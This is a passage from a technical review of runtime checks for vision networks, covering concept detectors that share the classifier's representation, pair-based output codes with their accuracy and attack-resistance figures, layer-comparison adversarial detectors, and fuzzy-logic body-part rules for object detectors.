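Mikriukov and colleagues also found some trucks in clusters made up mostly of cars. The dataset they used counts pickups and vans as trucks. They note that such confusion between classes can spread through later layers and lead to a wrong label. A detector that reads those layers may then be wrong too.

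### How a detector can share the network's mistake

Nanda and colleagues allow their concept detectors to read any hidden layer, but in their formula the detectors read the last one, which also feeds the class output. The class prediction g(z) and the concept score e(z) are therefore computed from the same representation z.

Suppose a photograph of a husky produces exactly the same z as a typical truck. The head labels the husky "truck", and the wheel detector reports wheels. The label and the detector's output agree, so the check accepts a wrong prediction. Better training images for the detector, a nonlinear detector or a thousand extra concepts would not help, because any function of z gives the same output for both images.

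Two pictures rarely have identical representations, but similar ones can be enough for the detector to give both pictures the same answer. For a linear detector, the scores of two representations can differ by at most the length of w times the distance between them. In the earlier worked example, w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) has a length of 0.94, and the photograph scored 0.6. Any picture whose representation lies within 0.2 of the photograph's must score at least 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60. With a probability threshold of 0.5, the detector will report wheels whether or not the picture shows any.

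The detector can do better if the representation is sound and the head misuses it. For example, a representation might consist of three numbers that measure fur, wheels and road. Nearly every truck in the training set stood on a road, so the head learned to compute the truck logit as wheels + road and the husky logit as fur. The wheel detector learned to ignore the road, and its score before the sigmoid is 4 × wheels − 2.

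| Photograph | Fur | Wheels | Road | Truck logit | Husky logit | Wheel probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a road | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.998 | Right, passes |
| Husky on a road | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 | Wrong, flagged |
| Husky in a coat behind two round black bowls, on a road | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.998 | Wrong, passes |

The plain husky on the road is a head error, a wrong prediction caused by the head misusing an accurate representation. The representation correctly indicates fur and no wheels, but the head gives the road too much weight. The husky in the coat is an encoder error, a wrong prediction caused by a misleading representation. The encoder has missed the fur and mistaken the bowls for wheels, so it produces the same representation as it does for the truck.

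*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) uses this distinction to work out which part of a network needs repair. When both faults occur on the same image, the paper counts the case as an encoder error, because changing the encoder means updating the head as well. Its counts for a ResNet18 network appear below, with the vision-language models used to obtain them.

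Many mistakes are less clear-cut than the ones in the table. If z lies halfway between a typical husky and a typical truck, the head's confidence will be low and the wheel probability may be close to 0.5. The check might flag the prediction, but the low softmax confidence would probably have been reason enough to doubt it. A concept check adds the most when the head's confidence is high and the detector's output clearly contradicts the prediction.

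### Moving the detector to an earlier layer

The same mistake can be an encoder error or a head error, depending on where the engineer splits the network. Suppose the network confuses bowls with wheels because of layers in its second half. Those layers belong to the encoder if the split comes just before the output, which makes the confusion an encoder error, but they belong to the head if the split comes halfway through. A detector at the halfway point may still be able to tell bowls from wheels, because two pictures can produce different activations there and identical ones later. If their activations are already identical at the halfway point, later layers can't separate them.

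In the extreme case, the split would be at the pixels, so every mistake would be a head error and a good enough detector could catch them all. But it would have to recognize wheels from raw pixels, which takes a whole network. A linear detector can't do this well, as Alain and Bengio found when they trained a probe on raw pixels.

An earlier detector is likely to catch more encoder errors but also raise more false alarms. If the network labels 1,000 pictures "truck" and 100 of those labels are wrong, a late detector might flag 20 of the mistakes and 45 real trucks, while a detector in the middle might flag 50 mistakes and 180 real trucks. With the middle detector, the share of flagged pictures that are mistakes falls from 31% to 22%, and someone has to check 230 pictures instead of 65.

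A detector may also get extra information without going back many layers. If a transformer's head takes only the summary token as input, a detector on the last block's patch tokens gets values that the head doesn't. In a network that pools its last grid, the unpooled grid likewise contains information that the head doesn't receive. These detectors still depend on all the layers before them, so if an early layer has blurred the difference between bowls and wheels, the patch tokens and the summary token will both be misleading.

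### Comparing layers without concepts

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, built a detector that compares layers directly, without concepts, to catch adversarial images, the deliberately altered pictures described earlier. They first measured how much the difference between a picture and an altered version of it grew from each layer to the next, in 12 combinations of dataset and network. After cropping, flipping or random noise, 3.6% of pairs showed unusually large growth at some layer. After an attack, 87.5% did, and on average the largest jump made up 70% of the total.

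A program checking a new picture has no clean copy to compare it with, so Yun and colleagues look for the jump indirectly. They train small networks on ordinary images to reconstruct the intermediate layers' representations from the final layer's. If an attack has made a husky's final representation look like a truck's, the reconstructed intermediate representations should also look like a truck's. The actual ones may still look like a husky's, which makes the reconstruction error large. The recovery score depends on how large the errors are and how concentrated they are in a few layers.

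That method can't cover the step from the final representation to the logits, because there is no later layer from which to reconstruct the logits. A separate score covers this step using a few learned transformations that change an ordinary image's intermediate representations but leave its prediction nearly the same. The score is high when the transformations change the prediction a lot relative to how much they change the intermediate representations. The full detector puts both scores on a common scale and adds their squares. Fitting it requires ordinary images, but no class labels or examples of attacks.

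The detector did well against attackers who didn't know about it. On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet, its AUROC was 99.85% against a simple one-step attack and 95.95% against Square Attack, which sees only the network's outputs. On ImageNet, with a different network, the AUROC was 91.19% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a very small change to the image.

An attacker who knows about the detector is much harder to stop. Yun and colleagues ran attacks that tried to change the class and lower the detector's recovery score at the same time, with the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary images. An ordinary network and the detector together withstood only 21% to 23% of these attacks. The attacker's two goals conflicted in 99.8% of 1,000 successful attacks, meaning that the direction that favoured a wrong class went against the direction that lowered the recovery score. This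 conflict was too weak to protect an ordinary network, but the detector and a network trained to resist attacks together withstood 93% of attacks.

The detector also adds 2.59 million parameters, about one and a half times as many as the classifier has, compared with the 23,085 calculated earlier for 45 linear concept detectors on ResNet18. Its threshold depends on the source of the images. A threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 5.58% on new images from the same source but could flag far too many images after a severe shift. Resetting it with ordinary images from the new source brought the false-alarm rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36% in five tests.

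These results show that comparing layers can reveal encoder errors caused by an attack. Ordinary mistakes may be harder to find this way, and the main experiments do not test them. For example, the bowls may look like wheels from an early layer onwards, so there would be no sudden jump to detect. A flag from this detector also shows only that the layers are inconsistent. With fur detectors at a middle layer and a late layer, a reviewer could see that fur was detected at the first but not the second, but someone would have to choose fur as a concept in advance.

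## Concepts built from class labels and checked against the prediction

Nanda and colleagues build what they call machine-checkable concepts from the training images' existing class labels. Each concept represents whatever a particular set of classes shares and the other classes lack, and nobody needs to know what that is.

### Concepts without extra labels

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and zebra. The concept cat/dog counts as present in every picture of a cat or a dog and absent from every picture of a zebra, so a program can fill in the concept labels from the class labels. The concept might correspond to paws, but Nanda and colleagues accept that it might equally correspond to a lack of stripes, or to a combination of features that has no name.

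Every non-empty set of classes defines a concept, so K classes give 2^K − 1 concepts, which is 1,023 for ten classes and about 10^30 for a hundred. To reduce the number, Nanda and colleagues suggest selecting concepts at random, keeping only sets of two or three classes, or dropping any concept that the detectors fail to learn. They also regard single-class concepts as redundant, presumably because these would mostly repeat the class prediction. Their main experiments use every pair of classes, which gives K(K − 1)/2 concepts, and each class belongs to K − 1 of them. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so it has 45 concepts, and each class belongs to nine.

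Some of the 45 pairs look odd, such as dog/airplane. It is hard to think of anything that dogs and airplanes share but cats and birds lack. A detector can still learn this pair by learning to recognize dogs and airplanes separately and reporting the concept for either. Nanda and colleagues expected detectors to do badly on meaningless concepts, which would make those concepts easy to find and drop. However, on 91% of the CIFAR-10 test images, all 45 detectors gave exactly the values that fit the network's label, so the odd pairs can't have been very hard to learn.

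Class labels have a practical advantage over named parts because they don't depend on which parts are visible. A truck seen from the front could fail a rule about wheels, but its training labels still include every truck concept.

The disadvantage is that the concept labels add no information to the class labels. If every wolf in the training set stands on snow, a detector for wolf/truck can learn to respond to snow, just as the network did. A husky on snow may then get the label "wolf" and all the wolf concepts, and the prediction will pass the check. The method therefore cannot reliably catch the mistake that motivated it when the network and the detectors are trained on the same photographs.

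### The pass rule

With four classes there are six pairs. Each class then has a row of six values, one per concept.

| Class | Cat/dog | Cat/car | Cat/truck | Dog/car | Dog/truck | Car/truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For a new picture, the program turns each detector's probability into 1 if it is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. It then compares the six results with the row of the class that the network predicted:

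agreement = (number of concepts that match the row) / (total number of concepts)

The prediction passes if the agreement is at least a threshold t. Correctly absent concepts count as much as correctly present ones.

Suppose the detectors output 111000. This matches the cat row exactly, so the label "cat" has an agreement of 6/6 and passes at any threshold. The dog row is 100110, which matches the output only in the first and last places. If the network had labelled the picture "dog", the agreement would be 2/6 and the check would flag the prediction at any threshold above one third. If the second detector wrongly outputs 0, giving 101000, the agreement with "cat" drops to 5/6, which still passes at t = 0.8 but fails at t = 1.

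Nanda and colleagues set t to 1 for the two datasets with ten classes and to 0.98 for CIFAR-100. They chose these values so that a reasonably large share of predictions would pass.

### A second classifier on the same features

*Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (Dietterich and Bakiri, 1995) builds classifiers out of yes-or-no models. It gives each class a row of zeros and ones, called a codeword, and trains one model for each column. The models' outputs for a new input form a string, and the classifier picks the class whose codeword differs from that string in the fewest places. If every two codewords differ in at least d places, the classifier still picks the right class when up to (d − 1)/2 of the models, rounded down, are wrong. Engineers use the same principle to repair messages sent over noisy lines.

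In the pair code, two classes share exactly one concept and differ in 2(K − 2) places. With ten classes they differ in 16 places, enough to correct 7 mistakes, and with a hundred they differ in 196, enough to correct 97. With four classes, the code may not correct the one mistake that its distance of 4 should allow, because some pairs are opposites. Car/truck is present exactly when cat/dog is absent, so the two detectors solve the same problem and are likely to make their mistakes together. With five or more classes, no two pairs are opposites.

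Codes with meaningful columns tend to do worse by this measure. Dietterich and Bakiri give a code for handwritten digits with six columns such as "contains a vertical line" and "contains a closed curve". The codewords for 4 and 5 differ in only one column, so an error in that column can turn one digit into the other.

The concept detectors can be seen as a second classifier that reads the same representation as the network's head, and the check tests whether the two classifiers agree. At t = 1 the check is stricter, because the detectors' output must match the predicted class's codeword exactly. On CIFAR-10, one wrong detector out of 45 would flag a correct prediction, although the code could correct seven such mistakes. Lowering t to 38/45, or about 0.84, would still guarantee that the predicted class has the nearest codeword.

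Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to output codes but say that output codes don't provide a conformity check with a built-in option to reject. They are wrong about rejection, because Dietterich and Bakiri use output codes to reject the least confident cases and plot the accuracy on the rest. Dietterich and Bakiri measure confidence by how much closer the nearest codeword is than the second nearest, using the models' probabilities instead of zeros and ones. One of their examples is a machine that reads postal codes and passes the uncertain envelopes to a person. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, later reported that such codes also give deep networks more meaningful probability estimates.

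The remaining difference is that an existing network supplies the label and the code only tests it. This matters to someone who has to keep a network that has already been approved. Mathematically, the check is still an output-code classifier, and a program compares its answer with the network's.

### How much the second classifier can add

*The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers* (Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues, 2026) defines a noiseless yes-or-no classifier as one that outputs the summed probabilities of the classes on its positive side. By this definition, an ideal pair detector for the concept cat/dog outputs the probability of "cat" plus the probability of "dog".

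Suppose the probabilities for a picture are 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.05 each for car and truck. The three cat concepts get 0.90, 0.65 and 0.65, and no other concept gets more than 0.35. The detectors output 111000, so the label "cat" passes. The predicted label passes whenever one class has more than half of the probability, because every pair that includes that class is then above 0.5 and every other pair is below 0.5.

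Now suppose the probabilities are 0.40 for cat, 0.35 for dog, 0.20 for car and 0.05 for truck. Only cat/dog, cat/car and dog/car are above 0.5, so the output is 110100. This matches the cat, dog and car rows in four places each, and at t = 1 the check flags the prediction whichever label the network gave.

With ideal detectors and t = 1, the check is therefore almost the same as testing whether the predicted class has a probability above 0.5, which a threshold on the network's confidence could do without any detectors. (With ten classes, a probability as low as 0.44 can pass, but only if the rest is spread evenly over the other nine.) Real detectors differ from ideal ones because a linear score can't exactly reproduce the sum of two softmax probabilities, and because each detector has its own fitting errors. Any information the check adds to the class probabilities has to come from these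 differences.

The detectors also tend to be wrong together. A wrong label passes at t = 1 on CIFAR-10 only if the detectors output the complete codeword of the wrong class. This requires 16 of the 45 detectors to be wrong at once, specifically the 16 where that codeword differs from the correct one. Such a combination of errors would almost never occur if the detectors made mistakes independently, but it occurred on 6.6% of the test images in the experiment by Nanda and colleagues.

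The reason, given in the previous section, is that the detectors and the head share a representation. Dietterich and Bakiri had already warned that output codes work only if the errors in different columns are fairly independent, and they listed what makes those errors independent as the main open question about their method. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) recommends making the columns as different from each other as possible, partly so that an image altered to fool one model is less likely to fool the others.

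Adding more concepts does little about errors that all the detectors share. Kumoi and colleagues model each detector's log-odds as the ideal value plus random noise, part of which is tied to classes. For example, a picture that looks slightly too much like a cat raises the score of every cat concept. They define an effective distance between codewords, which reduces the ordinary distance to account for shared noise, and prove that however long the code is, this distance can't exceed 2/s, where s is the variance of the class-level noise.

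Their experiments on CIFAR-100 classes are consistent with this limit. In tasks with 8, 10 or 12 classes, a triplet code had 2.5 to 4.5 times the ordinary distance of the pair code. But its average effective distance, which they estimated in a version of the task with known class probabilities, was at most 1.04 times the pair code's. On the real labels, the triplet code's error rate was 0.2 percentage points higher than the pair code's.

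Nanda and colleagues also tried triplets of classes, which raised the number of CIFAR-10 concepts from 45 to 120. The share of predictions that passed fell from 91% to 89%, and the accuracy of those predictions rose from 93% to 94%. These rounded figures imply that about half of the additional flagged predictions were wrong, a share similar to that with pairs, so the triplets seem to have worked mainly like a slightly stricter threshold.

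### Silent detectors and a hundred classes

The pass rule has a more specific problem when there are many classes. One hundred classes form 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). Nanda and colleagues report a total of 4,095, which is probably a slip because they also give 99 concepts per class.

If the detectors found no concepts in a CIFAR-100 picture, the prediction would pass with any of the 100 labels. The predicted class's 99 concepts would be missing, but the other 4,851 would be absent, as they should be, so the agreement would be 4,851/4,950, or exactly 0.98. That is the threshold for CIFAR-100, and a prediction passes if its agreement is at least the threshold.

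The paper does not include this calculation, which follows from the pass rule and the number of pairs. The result depends on the agreement exactly equalling the 0.98 threshold. A program that required more than 0.98 would flag the prediction. The published rule would also flag it if there really were 4,095 concepts, because the agreement would then be 0.976.

The tie also makes the rule simpler to describe. Let h be the number of detected concepts that include the predicted class and f the number that don't. There are 99 − h misses and f false detections, and the threshold allows 99 mismatches in total, so the prediction passes whenever f is no larger than h. For example, if baby/boy is the only concept detected, predictions of "baby" and "boy" both pass.

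Good detectors should also be silent on uncertain pictures. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.30, the next has 0.15 and the rest is spread thinly, no pair of classes adds up to 0.5. A check should flag such pictures, which are probably common for a network that gets only 59% of its test images right. The problem doesn't arise on CIFAR-10, because silence gives an agreement of 36/45, or 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1.

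One possible fix is to leave correct absences out of the score. For example, the ratio h / (99 + f) is 0 if the detectors find nothing and 1 if they match the codeword exactly.

### Accuracy and coverage

Nanda and colleagues tested the check on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network, froze it and fitted the pair detectors. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures in the other columns.

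| Dataset | Coverage | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if flagged | Share of errors that pass | Share of right predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 93% | 48% | 58% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 70% | 99% | 77% | 9% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84% | 65% | 30% | 72% | 8% |

In all three cases, predictions that pass the check are much more accurate than those that fail. The gain over accepting every prediction is smaller. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 89% for all predictions to 93% for those that pass.

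The check misses more than half of the CIFAR-10 errors. Of every 1,000 predictions, 910 pass, and 7% of those (about 64) are wrong. The check flags the other 90, and 52% of those (about 47) are wrong. So 64 of 111 errors pass, or 58%. A more detailed breakdown that Nanda and colleagues made for a survey gives 56%.

On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, the check misses only about 9% of the errors (between 5% and 13%, allowing for rounding), but it flags 30% of all predictions, and roughly three out of four flags are false alarms. Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of a review. On CIFAR-100, the check misses nearly three quarters of the errors, and about a third of the predictions that pass are wrong.

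The more important comparison is with the network's own confidence. Nanda and colleagues applied the temperature scaling method of Guo and colleagues to the same networks and accepted the predictions with the highest calibrated confidence, setting the cut-off to match the coverage of the concept check. The two methods had very similar accuracy, and the results were much the same at other thresholds. This is roughly what we would expect from the calculation with ideal detectors.

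For ordinary errors, the check did no better than a method that needs only one fitted number. It could still be useful if it flagged errors that low confidence misses, because a program could then combine the two methods. Nanda and colleagues compare the methods' totals but not which images each flagged.

A confidence threshold is also easier to adjust. The agreement can't be higher than 1, so a CIFAR-10 user who finds 93% accuracy too low can't make t any stricter. A user can keep raising a confidence threshold until very few predictions are left. The detectors could offer a similar range if the program used their probabilities, as Dietterich and Bakiri do, instead of rounding each one to 0 or 1. Dietterich and Bakiri's rejection curves also suggest a limit on the number of concepts. Very long codes usually did best when they rejected few cases, but codes of about 60 to 80 columns did better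 when they rejected many.

### Whether people find the flagged pictures hard

Nanda and colleagues suspected that the check flags pictures that are ambiguous even to people. They showed 344 of the CIFAR-10 test images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each picture appeared for one second, and the worker then had unlimited time to choose one of the ten classes. About 30 people judged each picture.

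The 344 images over-represented rare kinds of picture, so the researchers weighted the results to match the full test set. People chose the correct class 91% of the time when the prediction had passed the check and 83% of the time when it had been flagged. They also disagreed with each other more about the flagged pictures.

The more detailed results give a less flattering account of the check.

| Group of images | Share of test set | Network accuracy | Human accuracy |
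|---|---|---|---|
| Passed, network right | 84.6% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Passed, network wrong | 6.6% | 0% | 83.7% |
| Flagged, fewer than 6 concepts detected | 0.7% | 31.9% | 83.1% |
| Flagged, 6 to 12 concepts detected | 6.9% | 42.0% | 82.9% |
| Flagged, more than 12 concepts detected | 1.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% |

People found the pictures in the second row, whose wrong labels passed the check, about as hard as the flagged ones. Human difficulty therefore doesn't distinguish the errors the check catches from the ones it misses. The overall difference in difficulty between passed and flagged pictures comes from the large first group, where the network was right.

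The number of detected concepts may still help a reviewer. Each CIFAR-10 class has nine concepts, and an output with fewer than six means the detectors found too little evidence for any class. Nanda and colleagues divided the flagged pictures by how far people agreed on the class. Fewer than six concepts were detected in 75% of the pictures where the most popular answer got at most half of the votes, compared with 48% where it got more than half. Both percentages give the two groups of pictures equal weight, although one had 72 images and the other 172. A low count can therefore point to some pictures that people also find unclear, but only 0.7% of the test images had one, so low counts can account for few of the network's errors.

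### Pictures altered on purpose

The check did better on deliberately altered images. Nanda and colleagues took test images that the networks had classified correctly and altered them with four standard attack methods until the networks misclassified them. None of the attacks used information about the concept detectors.

On Fashion-MNIST, the check flagged at least 99% of the altered images for every method. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 98% to 100% for three of the methods but only 41% for the fourth, DeepFool. It isn't clear why DeepFool was harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, the rates were between 45% and 50%. The lenient threshold may be part of the reason, because an alteration that only stops the detectors from activating would pass the check. Among unaltered images that were correctly classified, the check flagged 25% on Fashion-MNIST, 5% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on CIFAR-100.

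An attacker who knows about the check has to change the label and the detected concepts together. Nanda and colleagues used the L2 distance to measure how much such an attack had to alter each picture. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The table gives its mean and spread.

| What the attack has to defeat | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
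| The class label only | 0.31 ± 0.20 | 0.26 ± 0.14 |
| The label and a calibrated confidence threshold | 0.35 ± 0.20 | 0.49 ± 0.22 |
| The label and the concept check | 5.31 ± 5.62 | 3.16 ± 2.85 |

On average, attacks had to change a picture 17 times as much on CIFAR-10 and 12 times as much on Fashion-MNIST to defeat the concept check as to change the label alone. On CIFAR-10, the distances were 5.31 and 0.31. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, the first distance changes each value by about 0.10 and the second by less than 0.006. The confidence threshold made attacks only slightly harder, so resistance to attack is where the concept check clearly outperformed temperature scaling.

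The spread of the distances on CIFAR-10 is larger than the mean, and a distance can't be negative, so a few pictures must have needed very large changes while many others needed much less than 5.31. An attacker who can choose among pictures would pick the ones that need small changes. The designers of the check also measured these distances with only one attack, which they ran themselves, and a better attack might succeed with smaller changes.

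Nanda and colleagues then asked people to spot the altered pictures. People did no better than guessing when the attack had changed only the label, but they were right 85% of the time when it had also defeated the concept check. In a second version of the survey, each person saw the original and the altered picture side by side and had to say which was altered. They were right 59% of the time for the label-only attack and 96% for the attack on both. Each survey used 50 altered pictures and 25 people. Visible changes offer some protection if a person looks at the pictures, but an automatic system would accept any that pass the check.

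An earlier check, proposed for face recognition by Tao and colleagues in 2018, shows why such results need outside testing. As *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (2025) describes, the check strengthened the neurons tied to features such as the eyes and nose and flagged a picture if this changed the label. Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that its detection rate fell to 0% when the attacker would accept any wrong label, even if the attack was not designed to evade the check. *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) reports that the method still works against Carlini's attack with different settings, but is very sensitive to those settings.

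### Small networks and pretrained ones

Nanda and colleagues say that users can add their concepts to off-the-shelf, pretrained networks, but they tested only simple convolutional networks of their own and left pretrained ones for later work. The check did worst on the largest task, which had 100 classes.

Kumoi and colleagues came closer to the intended use. They compressed the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to 128 numbers per image and fitted a logistic regression for every pair of classes, which gives 32,640 detectors for 256 classes. The nearest-codeword classifier built from these detectors misclassified 12.8% of the validation images, compared with 15.6% for an ordinary logistic regression that predicted the classes from the same 128 numbers. With 128 classes the error rates were 10.2% and 12.1%, and with 16 classes both were 3.7%.

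Pair detectors can therefore work well on a large network that someone else trained, and together they can be more accurate than a simple class head fitted to the same features. But Kumoi and colleagues used the detectors to choose the class, not to check the label that ResNet-50's own head gave. They also stopped at 256 classes because the number of pairs becomes impractical beyond about 300. All 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 499,500 detectors.

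## Logical rules over named parts in object detectors

Named parts such as arms and legs need their own labels, unlike concepts built from class labels, but they let an engineer check a network against knowledge that its class labels don't contain. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tested the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person" on two public object detectors without changing either network. Their program raises an alarm if a network's activations indicate an arm where the network reports no person.

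An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a class and a score between 0 and 1. If it misses a pedestrian, it may output nothing for a program to check, whereas a classifier always outputs a label. Confidence scores alone therefore can't reveal every missed object, as *TRIM* (2026) points out in presenting a monitor for networks that find objects in laser scans. A rule that starts from a named part, such as an arm, can still apply when the detector draws no box around the person.

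### Sufficient and necessary rules

A concept can be sufficient or necessary for a class. In Dankworth and Schwalbe's stop-sign example, being red and octagonal is sufficient, while being octagonal is necessary, so anything that isn't octagonal isn't a stop sign.

A prediction breaks a sufficient rule when the concepts are present but the network does not detect the class, which can reveal a missed object. It breaks a necessary rule when the network detects the class without the concept, which can reveal a false detection. The earlier rule that trucks must have wheels is necessary, and the body-part rule is sufficient.

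### Fitting the part detectors

The two networks are Mask R-CNN, built on a ResNet-50, and EfficientDet D1, which is about a third the size. Schwalbe and colleagues downloaded both already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled boxes around objects.

COCO has no masks for arms or legs, but it marks keypoints such as shoulders, elbows and wrists on many people. The researchers used these points to draw their own masks, with a filled circle for each eye, wrist or ankle and a strip connecting the joints of each arm or leg. The width of each circle or strip was 5% of the person's estimated height. The researchers treated hidden keypoints as absent.

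Each part detector is a 1×1 convolution on one layer, followed by a sigmoid, and outputs a map of scores. Its training images all contained the part, so they all showed people. The table shows how well the maps matched the masks on COCO's validation images. Overlap is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either, with both counts summed over all the images. Layer numbers follow each network's own numbering.

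| Part | Mask R-CNN layer | Overlap, tuned threshold | Overlap, threshold 0.5 | EfficientDet layer | Overlap, tuned threshold | Overlap, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 3 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 5 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Arm | 4 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Leg | 3 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Ankle | 3 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Wrist | 4 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

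These detectors are weak. Two masks of equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share only half of their pixels, and with an overlap of 0.14 they share a quarter. The networks' own person boxes reached 0.81 for Mask R-CNN and 0.68 for EfficientDet. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, which mark arms as strips of fixed width, unlike real arms.

### Calibration by Laplace approximation

The rule treats each part score as a degree of truth, so a score of 0.9 should mean more than one of 0.6, and the size of the gap should be meaningful too. A part detector fitted in the usual way may be overconfident, because fitting keeps only the best set of weights and discards others that fit the training data almost as well.

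The Laplace approximation takes those other weights into account. It measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and represents the plausible weights by a bell-shaped distribution centred on the best ones. The distribution is wide in directions where the loss is flat, since the data say little about those weights. For a new pixel, the program averages the probabilities that all these plausible weights would give. A standard formula for this average is

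p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where m is the score from the best weights and v is the variance of the score across the plausible ones. A score of 2 normally gives a probability of 0.88. If v is 4, the divisor is 1.60 and the probability drops to 0.78. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, but here the divisor depends on the pixel, so a pixel unlike the training data moves closer to 0.5.

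The full calculation also tracks how the uncertainties in different weights are related. This would take too much computation for a whole network, but it is feasible for a part detector, which has few weights.

Calibration made little difference to detectors fitted with ordinary binary cross-entropy. Schwalbe and colleagues measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins. For the Mask R-CNN part detectors, calibration reduced this gap from 0.146 to 0.140 on average. With a loss that rewards overlap between masks, calibration reduced it from 0.621 to 0.451, so the choice of loss affected the gap much more than calibration did.

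### Logic with degrees of truth

In ordinary logic, a statement is either true or false. "If a, then b" is false only when a is true and b is false, so it means the same as "not a, or b". A program can apply this to network outputs by rounding each score to 0 or 1, but then a score of 0.51 counts as much as one of 0.99.

Fuzzy logic lets statements have any truth value from 0 to 1. It replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic that gives the usual answers when every value is 0 or 1. In the version called product logic:

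- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = ab
- a or b = a + b − ab

Putting 1 − a in place of a in the formula for "or" gives the truth of "if a, then b":

(1 − a) + b − (1 − a)b = 1 − a + ab

Suppose a pixel on someone's forearm has an arm score of 0.8 and a wrist score of 0.5. The truth value of "this is a body part" is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.9. The only person box covering the pixel has a score of 0.2. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the rule's truth value is 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, and the alarm value for the pixel is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

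The alarm value simplifies to a(1 − b), so it is high only if the part score a is high and the person score b is low. It is not the probability of an error, because multiplying probabilities like this is valid only for independent events, and arm and wrist scores are related.

Other fuzzy logics use different arithmetic but agree with ordinary logic at 0 and 1.

| Logic | Truth of "if a, then b" | Truth for a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | Alarm value |
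|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rounding at 0.5 | False only if a rounds to 1 and b to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 1 − a + ab | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Łukasiewicz | The smaller of 1 and 1 − a + b | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Gödel | The larger of 1 − a and b | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The definition of "if" matters more than the choice among these logics. Product logic also has a version of "if" whose truth value is b/a whenever b is smaller than a. On a background pixel with a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, this version gives a truth value of 0.05 and an alarm value of 0.95, although there is almost no sign of a body part. The formula 1 − a + ab gives an alarm value of only 0.02. In preliminary tests, the b/a version produced many false alarms, even after the researchers set very low part scores to zero.

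A program can also learn the logical operations from examples. *When Rule Violations Are Rare* (2026) mines rules from training labels, arranges them as networks of logical gates, and trains the gates instead of fixing their formulas.

### From pixels to an alarm

For each image, the program enlarges the part maps to a common size and combines the five part scores at every pixel with "or". It also turns the person boxes into a map by giving each pixel inside a box that box's score and every other pixel 0. It then applies the rule at each pixel to produce a map of alarm values, which shows where the suspected error is. A car could use this map to ignore alarms far from its path.

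The rule as written requires a person close to the body part, because an enlarged part map can extend past the edge of a correct box. A version that checked nearby pixels gave better results but used a lot of memory, so the main experiments used only the person score at the same pixel as the body part.

To get one value per image, the program averages the alarm values in every 33 by 33 pixel window and takes the highest average. The window is about as tall as a typical head in the test images. Averaging keeps a single noisy pixel from raising an alarm.

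Averaging also weakens alarms for thin body parts. An arm 10 pixels wide that runs straight through the window covers 330 of its 1,089 pixels. If each of those pixels has an alarm value of 0.72 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.22, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss the arm. Schwalbe and colleagues found that the best threshold was consistently far from 0.5, and this averaging may be one reason.

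They counted an image as faulty if, in at least one window, half or more of the pixels lay inside a labelled person box but had a person score below 0.5. Because this measures uncovered area, a predicted box that is much too small can make an image count as faulty, while a missed person whose box measures 15 by 30 pixels does not. The count depends heavily on window size, rising from 27.7% of the images with 33-pixel windows to 95% with single pixels.

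### How well the alarms matched the errors

The table compares the rounded rule with product logic, before and after calibration. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty images that the monitor flags).

| Measure | Network | Rounded rule | Product logic | Product logic, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for pixels | Mask R-CNN | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
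| AUROC for pixels | EfficientDet | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.847 |
| AUROC for images | Mask R-CNN | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| AUROC for images | EfficientDet | 0.671 | 0.689 | 0.696 |
| F1 for images, threshold 0.5 | Mask R-CNN | 0.146 | 0.244 | 0.243 |
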